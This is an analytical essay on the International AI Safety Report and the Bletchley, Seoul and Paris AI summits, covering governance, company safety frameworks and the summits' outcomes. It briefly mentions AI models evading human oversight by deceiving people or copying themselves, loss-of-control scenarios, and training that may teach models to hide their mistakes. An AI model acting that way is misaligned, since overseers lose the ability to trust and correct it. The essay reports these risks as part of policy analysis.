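Mila and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) share the secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, it advises Bengio on which writers to appoint and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. Britain agreed with the other countries to keep its secretariat role until they find a permanent international home for the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

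IPCC delegates must approve every sentence of a summary, but no government or company can delete a sentence from the AI report, because the chair and his writers have the final say. Officials on the panel did comment on the drafts, companies reviewed them, and the writers adopted feedback where they thought it necessary. So the UK government's claim, on the same web page, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" can't be quite right. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence governments and companies had, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments.

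### Is it a consensus?

Participants at the summit spoke of an urgent need for "a shared international consensus" on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Under the working rules, the writers have the more modest task of stating where experts agree and explaining where and why they disagree.

The product is a consensus report in the narrow sense that a large group of experts put their names to a common text, but their agreement has limits. According to an earlier disclaimer, the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any contributor or of any supporting government. The 2026 edition has a softer version of this disclaimer.

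The contributors acknowledge that they disagree on the substance. In the executive summary of the interim edition, they write that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. On mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control over AI, they report "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* focused on this disagreement. In the first full edition, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

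Such passages are useful when they explain the disagreement, as some do. The interim edition attributes many of the differing views on risk to different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well those measures will work. A minister who reads this learns that two scientists may agree about today's models and still disagree about the danger because only one of them expects governments to act.

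Bommasani gives an example from the first full edition of experts agreeing on how to ask a question but not on the answer. Experts largely agree that the right measure for models anyone can download is "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that such a model adds to what people could already do without it, but they disagree on how large that risk is. This agreement still helps negotiators because it rules out arguments that count every misuse of an open model as a harm caused by its openness.

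Bommasani, who helped write all three editions, calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and thinks it should remain a synthesis. Producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He wants researchers to form a consensus elsewhere and the report's writers to pass it on. He thinks summits are too political for this and their discussions do not go deep enough, so he proposes NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

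He suggests starting with small trials. A standing group of researchers would work on agreed questions throughout the year. The conference could invite papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates and poll researchers before and afterwards to measure how much they agree. One of his test questions is whether laws should use thresholds of computing power. Some researchers support them if regulators design them well, others think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use it only together with more direct measures. Another test question is which safety tests are reliable enough for a law to require.

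NeurIPS depends on AI companies for much of its funding and many of its participants, so a consensus formed there might look like the industry's. Bommasani admits this and thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage it. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before years of work within the IPCC brought them together.

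A more serious difficulty is that, in Bommasani's account of the IPCC, authors who need agreement tend to favour expected outcomes that they can put numbers on, which can push extreme possibilities out of the text. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks, so a report limited to what researchers agreed on might contain the least about the catastrophic harms that governments had named in the Bletchley Declaration. Bommasani's proposal looks promising for technical questions such as which tests to trust. On the likelihood of catastrophe, scientists can probably offer nothing better for now than a fair account of their disagreement.

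### Objections to scope and authorship

The dispute about scope began at the summit. Some participants argued that AI's effects on society already threatened democracy, human rights and equality, and were as urgent as frontier risks. The UK government replied in its summary that governments can address both. The interim and first full editions of the report largely covered both, with sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on cyberattacks and loss of control.

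The reply became weaker in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to emerging risks and dropped these four subjects. Bengio argues that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN Scientific Panel, which can cover the wider concerns. This division of labour is sensible if the panel does cover them, but people who read only the 2026 edition will get less help with harms that are already common.

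Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, also objected to the tone. He was the only one of the 32 panel members with a differing view printed in the interim edition. He called the report "excessively negative" and warned that readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and regulation, and considered the inattention to human rights assessments a significant flaw. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he describes his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so he may also have been speaking for them.

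The interim report partly answers this objection by stating that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that societies and governments will decide it. Seoighe knew this and still thought the language gave the wrong impression. The report also says it does not try to assess all of AI's benefits. That follows from its task, but a minister deciding whether to restrict a technology needs to know what would be lost by restricting it, and will need other sources for that.

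The report's lack of regional balance is mainly a problem among its writers. None of the 33 writers named in the 2026 edition lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or India. The panel is broader, with members from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and India, and the senior advisers include people at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. The imbalance still matters because the writers decide what the report is about, even though advisers can correct their drafts. The IPCC faced the same complaint in its early years.

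In 2024 Bengio said he would like the next edition to cover in more depth the global "AI divide", people's unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. The first full edition has a section on the divide in AI research and development. The 2026 edition, with its narrower scope, has no such section, but it does report how unevenly AI has been adopted across regions.

The writers depend on companies for sources as well as for review. In the interim edition, they mark a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint (a paper released before peer review) and at least half its authors work for one. Half of the first 40 references carry the mark. The share is probably lower in the chapters on risk, since these early references mostly describe the models. But the rule misses papers that company researchers published at conferences, such as OpenAI's well-known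 paper on GPT-3.

The writers respond that they cannot describe frontier AI without the companies that build it, and that the marks let readers judge the evidence for themselves. They also keep control of the text when companies comment on it, which addresses the risk that companies will shape the wording. However, companies may still leave results unpublished, and their reviewers have no obligation to reveal them.

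Bengio has included some researchers who think the project exaggerates the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, contributed to the same editions as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that humanity could lose control of it. Their inclusion is the best evidence that Bengio did not recruit only people who share his views.

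But the written rules protect dissenting governments better than dissenting scientists. Only panel members have a right to record a differing view, so a writer or senior adviser who loses an argument can either accept the chair's wording or withdraw. The interim edition had a section of differing views, but neither full edition does. Perhaps the panel had settled its disagreements by then, or nobody wanted to be named. A short signed note from any contributor who asked for one would be easy to include and would make the others' agreement more convincing.

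### A question before a rule

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, India and Brazil, which had agreed to the Declaration, are not on the list, and neither is any African country. The governments said they would plan to build their own capacity to test models and to share results where this was safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready in time for those models.

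Participants also raised bolder measures. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, at least above a certain level of capability, or that governments should test models during training. Participants even discussed a limit on how often a model may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI that runs critical infrastructure. They adopted none of these ideas and left them for the summits in South Korea and France.

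Support therefore shrank as the proposals came closer to constraining anyone. All the countries present backed a scientific report, about a third joined the plan for testing, and none accepted a binding rule. Thirty countries nominated someone to review the science, which a government had little reason to do if it planned to ignore the findings. This suggests that governments didn't choose a report only to look active while committing to little, though nothing they signed at Bletchley Park rules out that motive.

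The Bletchley summit took place before Bengio's team had started writing its report, so it cannot show that a shared assessment changes what governments will accept. The closest thing to a common text on the science was a discussion paper by the British government, which also hosted the summit. The summit does provide a dated record of what each government was willing to endorse before the report's first edition, which can be compared with later commitments.

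## Seoul 2024: an interim report and promises from companies

Bengio's team published its interim report in May 2024, days before the second AI summit opened in Seoul. South Korea and Britain co-chaired the summit on 21 and 22 May. Governments agreed on three texts, and sixteen companies signed a fourth.

### What the interim report found

In 2019 the leading language model, GPT-2, could not always count to ten. Bengio and his co-authors write that by early 2024 the best models could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and score highly on university entrance exams. Developers had achieved this mostly by spending more on training and by refining known methods. The computing power used to train the most advanced models was growing about fourfold a year, and the datasets 2.5-fold. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 first scored about 42.5%, and researchers later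 got it to score 84.3%. But the authors were wary of test scores, because developers had accidentally trained some models on the answers to such tests.

The interim report found good evidence only for familiar harms, such as scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs. It found no strong evidence that the models of the time could help someone make a biological weapon, and no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated hacking. Experts broadly agreed that these models were not capable enough to escape human control. The report also concluded that no known technique gave strong assurance against harm. Its finding on biological weapons was out of date by 2025, when several companies could no longer rule out that their models could help someone make one.

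The experts disagreed most about how fast AI would improve. Some thought much more computing power and moderately better techniques could bring existing kinds of models to human level on most intellectual tasks. Others thought these models lacked common sense, causal reasoning and a flexible understanding of the world, and that more computing power would not give them these abilities. On that view, progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and may take many years.

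A second dispute was over how long the spending could continue. The largest technology companies had enough cash to multiply the scale of training by 100 to 1,000, but they might run short of text, chips or electricity. If the trend held, then by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training computation as the largest models of 2023.

Researchers could predict fairly well how much better a larger model would do on average, but not which particular abilities it would gain, or when. This makes it hard for a government to regulate before a dangerous ability appears. One response is to decide in advance what to do if a model acquires such an ability, and the companies' promises in Seoul took this form. People can agree to such a promise whether they expect the ability next year or in twenty years.

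### Three government texts

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces the three texts governments agreed on. The table adds the companies' commitments.

| Text | Who agreed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and cooperate on safety research |
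| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same ten countries and the EU | Use shared scientific assessments to guide policy "where appropriate", and work towards a network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Work out when the risks of frontier AI become severe, and aim to have proposals before the Paris summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds by the Paris summit |

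China and Brazil had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but neither country's name is on any of the three government texts. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the Ministerial Statement.

The ministers were more specific about danger than governments had been at Bletchley Park. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help people outside governments develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds with companies, academics and civil society.

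The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the Seoul Ministerial Statement as an agreement to "develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, ministers expressed only a plan and "the ambition of developing proposals", and no country committed to applying a threshold once it existed.

Ministers only "note" the interim report, using the verb that small island states had found too weak at Katowice. They also resolve to work together on future such reports. The ten countries behind the Statement of Intent go a little further and say they intend to use assessments such as Bengio's to "guide and align" their policies, though only "where appropriate".

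### How the company commitments work

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. A database of AI policy documents holds a copy of what they signed, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to take these steps:

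1. Set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".
2. Assess whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close to one. This means assessing the risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
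3. Say which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, and what the company will do if a model crosses it. If no safeguard is enough, the company will not develop or release the model at all.
4. Publish all of this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. The company can hold back sensitive details, but should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

OpenAI's framework is one example, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. One threshold in the framework is reached when a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If testers find that a new model can do this, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A higher threshold is reached when a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new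 threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Each company decides which risks are intolerable, tests its own model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. *New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the summit, called this possibly the best commitment short of signing up to one specific policy. The writer worried that almost nobody checked what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

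### Did the report lead to the promises?

The interim report probably didn't lead to the company commitments, because it came out only a few days before them. Sixteen companies from six countries could hardly have negotiated eight paragraphs in that time, so they had probably settled most of the wording earlier. The companies also had no part in drafting the report. If the report did influence the commitments, it more plausibly did so through British officials, who ran its secretariat while their government was preparing the summit. Other governments' nominees had also seen a draft.

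But the central idea is older than the report. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and companies began to publish them that September. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards at each one and be ready to pause. The government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies. So by the end of 2023, the UK had already recommended most of what the companies later promised in Seoul.

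Bengio and his co-authors, citing company documents, reported that thresholds were already an "increasingly common practice" among developers. They warned that researchers still needed to find out whether keeping to any particular set of thresholds would hold risk at an acceptable level.

The interim report also described stricter methods from other industries, which the companies did not adopt. In nuclear power, a regulator sets the acceptable risk, and operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Makers of aircraft and medical devices must give their regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product stays within the permitted risk. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk limit and judges whether it has met it. If the report had shaped the commitments, they would probably reflect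 some of these ideas or the warning about thresholds.

One passage in the Ministerial Statement may owe more to the report. Ministers ask for more data on highly capable agents, and Bengio's team had found that agents were unreliable but improving quickly. On one software engineering test, agents' accuracy had risen about sevenfold in a few months compared with GPT-4. But researchers had worried about autonomous systems for years, so ministers could have picked up the concern from many sources.

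The report's later name seems to have come from governments. The interim edition is called the "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", but governments call it the "International AI Safety Report" in the Statement of Intent, as does South Korea's science minister in his foreword to the interim edition. Bengio's team used the shorter name for the next edition.

The interim report's clearest effect was that ministers promised to support further editions, though this partly renewed what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park.

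### Who published a framework

The Paris programme included no follow-up on the company promises, so outsiders checked them. An early, undated version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the best available count for the February 2025 deadline, by which time there were twenty signatories. The UK government added new names to the official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in an update of 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

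Eleven of the twenty companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven had published nothing. Because METR's list has no date, one or two of the eleven may have published slightly late.

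Nvidia later published its framework, and xAI replaced its draft. Six signatories still had no framework in METR's later list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The companies promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories just after the deadline and concluded that ten had missed at least one component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something.

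In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. By this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the core of what they promised.

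The frameworks that do have thresholds often word them loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would reach 51%.

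These scores do not measure whether companies kept their Seoul commitments, because the criteria are much stricter, but some of the findings are still relevant. The companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies had also promised to explain changes to their approach, yet some later versions of their frameworks weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The researchers scored documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

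In 2026 the Seoul commitments are still voluntary, and they carry no penalty for a signatory that never published a framework. California now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to have one. At the time of the summit, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

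### The network of AI safety institutes

The Statement of Intent, whose signatories shared an "ambition" to build an international network for AI safety science, had a more direct sequel. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They say in their mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), that they are building on the Seoul text. Kenya joined although it had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become members in their own right.

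The members test advanced models, develop ways of testing them and help to write standards. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that each government largely decides how its own institute works.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The headline of Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, presents the change as part of a wider trend.

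UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the launch. They have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in testing, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This is close to what governments had described in the Statement of Intent, which was to exchange tests and datasets and make methods compatible. The new name arguably fits that work better than the old one, even if some governments also wanted to avoid the word "safety".

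The institutes' lack of access to models is a bigger problem than the name. The Seoul texts gave them no right to test a model before its release. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow such tests. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

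## Paris 2025: the first full report meets a divided summit

The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the third AI summit opened in Paris. It was expected to be presented there, as the interim edition had been in Seoul. But the summit ended with about sixty governments and organisations signing a statement that doesn't mention the report, and the United States and Britain refused to sign.

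### What the report found

France and Britain had publicly backed the report before the summit. In a joint foreword, France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called it a "global reference point" for decision-makers and said they expected it to lay the foundation for discussions in Paris. "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety", they added. The advisory panel that commented on drafts included an expert from France's national coordination office for AI, the chief scientific adviser in Kyle's ministry and an official from the US Department of Commerce, so all three governments could learn what the report would say before it was published.

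The 96 experts led by Bengio organised the text around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how well existing techniques reduce those risks. Since the interim edition, they had added a section on models that anyone can download and given more space to gaps in the evidence. The senior advisers included economists such as Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund, as well as computer scientists from Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

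Since May 2024, models had reached expert level on some tests of scientific reasoning and programming. Developers had achieved this partly by letting models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. If training computation kept growing at the same rate, some models would use about 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Most agents were still too unreliable for widespread use. The experts still disagreed about how fast progress would be.

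The evidence for some risks had become stronger. In new experiments, a model's plans for producing a biological weapon were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. One company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". A real attempt would still take considerable resources and expertise. Outsiders could not fully assess the danger because much of the relevant research is classified. Researchers had also built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. Experts still broadly agreed that no existing model could escape human control, but some thought a loss of control in the next several years was implausible and others thought it likely.

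Much of the report dealt with subjects that France would put at the centre of its summit. Many people could lose their current jobs to AI, although many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the loss. A few Western countries and China did most of the research, largely because other countries could not afford the computing power. A handful of companies dominated the market, so a single fault could disrupt banks and hospitals simultaneously if they relied on the same few models. The industry's use of energy, water and raw materials was growing, with no clear sign of slowing.

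The findings on safeguards were mostly discouraging. Developers tested their models with spot checks, which often missed hazards. No training method could reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs". Rewarding a model for answers people approve of may even train it to make its mistakes on difficult questions harder to notice. Bengio and his co-authors also warned that governments might neglect risk management if they thought it would put them behind in international competition.

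The report covered evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note in his own name, writing that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that progress could stay fast or accelerate. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that this kind of reasoning was becoming cheaper.

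In his note, Bengio interpreted the o3 scores cautiously. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how the model performed on open-ended work, and he said the available information could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the main text was written. Delegates who opened the report in Paris therefore had an assessment that its chair had qualified less than two months after it was written.

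### From "safety" to "action"

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. "Action" chiefly meant adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists three objectives: to give many users access to safe and reliable AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to govern it effectively and inclusively.

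The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust in AI. *From Safety to Action*, published by Tech Policy Press before the summit, noted that trust was no longer the event's "central pillar". Even so, Bengio's report had an obvious place in this theme, because France's official aim was to build trust on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues", according to *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a summary by the law firm Akin.

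More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, far more than at Bletchley Park. Around 100 side events took place over roughly ten days. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI over the next few years. A group of more than 60 European companies and investors pledged another €150 billion, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to add €50 billion.

Nine countries launched a platform to share data, computing power and expertise for public interest AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* names them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Other participants started a Coalition for Sustainable AI. The Paris Peace Forum had also selected about 50 public interest projects from around the world through a call for projects, according to a French background note of 7 February that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduces. A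 public consultation had drawn several thousand contributions.

France did not take its agenda from the full report, which was published only nine days before that note. That was too little time to organise a worldwide call for projects and a consultation. France may have taken some ideas from the interim edition, which had already covered jobs, energy and inequality between countries, but these were common subjects in debates about AI long before either edition.

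### Two views of the wider agenda

France argued that AI would change all of society, so a summit about it should cover more than the risks of a few advanced models. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron calls for systems that "serve everyone", with inclusive governance that preserves "our sovereignty". He also supported regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward", he said at the summit, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He reasoned that people would reject a technology they considered unreliable.

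Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-host, made a similar case on behalf of poorer countries. In remarks quoted in Connected to India's *Paris Summit* (2025), he argued that countries need common standards to "address risks and build trust" because AI develops and spreads very fast and countries depend on one another. He also wanted data sets without bias. In his closing remarks, summarised in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, he asked for a more inclusive Global Partnership on AI, an existing group of governments, that would address the needs of the Global South. He was less interested in the most extreme scenarios. In the address published by PMO India (2025), he said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their own future.

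The report supports much of this. It describes a gap in computing power, and a government whose researchers can't afford the chips to train a large model has reason to care more about access than about the safety tests of a company in California.

Critics mostly objected to what France had left out. Caroli writes that the capabilities of frontier models had grown enormously since Bletchley, but leaders preferred to talk about accelerating progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". None of the companies that had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit presented them on stage, and several used the time to show off new products. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complain that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction",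 which must have sounded dismissive to researchers who had just spent months reviewing the evidence on loss of control.

Defenders of the summit thought projects mattered more than speeches. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that meetings count when they produce "institutions, money, change and delivery". Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, disliked the final text but saw promise in the new foundation for public interest AI, if it got enough support and stayed independent.

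France had good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why it removed so much on frontier risk. Leaders at a meeting of 100 countries don't have time to discuss biological weapons in depth, but a sentence on frontier risk in the final text would have taken none of their time. Campos and Touzet mention a proposal for future summits to have two tracks, one for frontier AI and a broader one for AI's opportunities. Two tracks would have let France keep its five themes while a smaller group of governments worked through the report.

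### What governments signed

The final text is a short "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The copy published by Canada's Prime Minister lists 58 states as signatories, including China, India, Brazil and the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Press reports gave totals of 60 or 61.

The Statement does not name the International AI Safety Report. It lists science among the principles behind the signatories' actions but cites no scientific finding. The only assessment body it mentions is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN had not yet set up and which the signatories reaffirm their commitment to start. They "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, calling them essential to international cooperation on AI safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them.

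Ministers in Seoul had noted the interim edition of Bengio's report, but governments in Paris neither welcomed nor noted the full edition, so none had to declare what it thought of the findings. At the 2018 climate talks in Katowice, by contrast, governments spent hours arguing about whether to "welcome" or "note" a climate report.

The Statement makes few promises and sets no deadlines for the work it describes. Its signatories affirm six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and sustainability. They report on the new platform for public interest AI and welcome an observatory on AI's use of energy, to be run with the International Energy Agency. They also recognise the need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories. On risk, they say they will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue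 their work on transparency.

The table compares the wording with that of the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government had published fifteen months earlier.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Main areas of concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Information integrity |
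| Control of AI systems | "Unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned |
| Duty of frontier developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | None, but signatories note earlier voluntary commitments |
| Scientific work | A shared understanding of frontier risks and a research network | A future UN panel, observatories on jobs and energy |
| Promise to act on risk | "Identify, understand and as appropriate act" | Continue work on information integrity and transparency |

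The word "safety" appears four times in the Paris Statement, twice in references to the earlier summits. "Safe" also appears in two lists of desirable qualities, next to words such as "ethical" and "inclusive". A signatory could agree to all of this without believing frontier AI poses any special danger.

The Paris Statement contains no risk thresholds and no plan to develop them, even though the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by this summit. Bengio and his co-authors had also listed sensible thresholds among the questions on which researchers most wanted progress.

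The larger number of signatories may partly explain the weaker wording. Of the 58 states that signed, 34 had not nominated anyone to the report's advisory panel, although 21 of those are EU members and the EU had its own nominee. Caroli notes that the size of the summit made consensus much harder. But 22 of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration also signed in Paris, and they had already accepted much stronger language. France and India could have repeated a sentence from Bletchley without asking China, Japan or Germany to accept anything new.

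Six of the Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. All six had nominated experts to the report's panel. Apart from those of Britain and the United States, the absences drew little attention and may have had nothing to do with the text.

### Why the United States refused

The American government did not immediately give detailed reasons for its refusal. The best public guide to those reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February, although he did not mention the Statement. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

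Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. For example, he said that smaller firms pay heavily to comply with the EU's privacy law, and that some block European users to avoid the risk of a fine. He also criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which he said made American companies police opinions. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

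Vance's most interesting argument was that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from companies that already lead the market, so governments should ask whether a rule protects the public or the company. This concern is reasonable, because a requirement to run expensive tests before release costs a large developer a small share of its budget but could stop a start-up from competing at all. Bengio and his co-authors had also counted market concentration among the systemic risks.

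The main dispute in Paris turned out to be about the downsides of regulation, and the report contained almost no evidence on them. It explicitly does not discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of AI development, and it leaves most of AI's benefits out of its scope. Delegates therefore could not use it to judge whether Vance was right about regulation in general.

Vance's argument does not explain the refusal very well either, because the Statement regulates nothing. According to Caroli, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, adds that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk and to a role for the UN. The final text mentions the environment and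 the UN but not existential risk. Negotiators may have removed that reference from an earlier draft without winning over the Americans, or Torchio, who gives no source for the claim, may be mistaken.

The change of president mattered more to JD Vance's speech than anything in the report. The Biden administration had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and nominated the American member of the panel. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, nine days before the report came out. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a complete rejection of Europe's precautionary approach. Vance was stating the new government's general policy, and he would probably have given much the same speech without the report.

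### Why Britain refused

Britain's position was harder to understand, because it had started the summits, paid for the report and co-signed its foreword. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

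The complaint about security is accurate, since the Statement does not mention national security and leaves out the concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology that Britain had put into the Bletchley Declaration. On this reading, the United States refused to sign because it wanted less in the text about global cooperation, while Britain wanted more about danger and about how that cooperation would work. Campos and Touzet accept that the British explanation may show the government was defending the legacy of Bletchley. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated concern.

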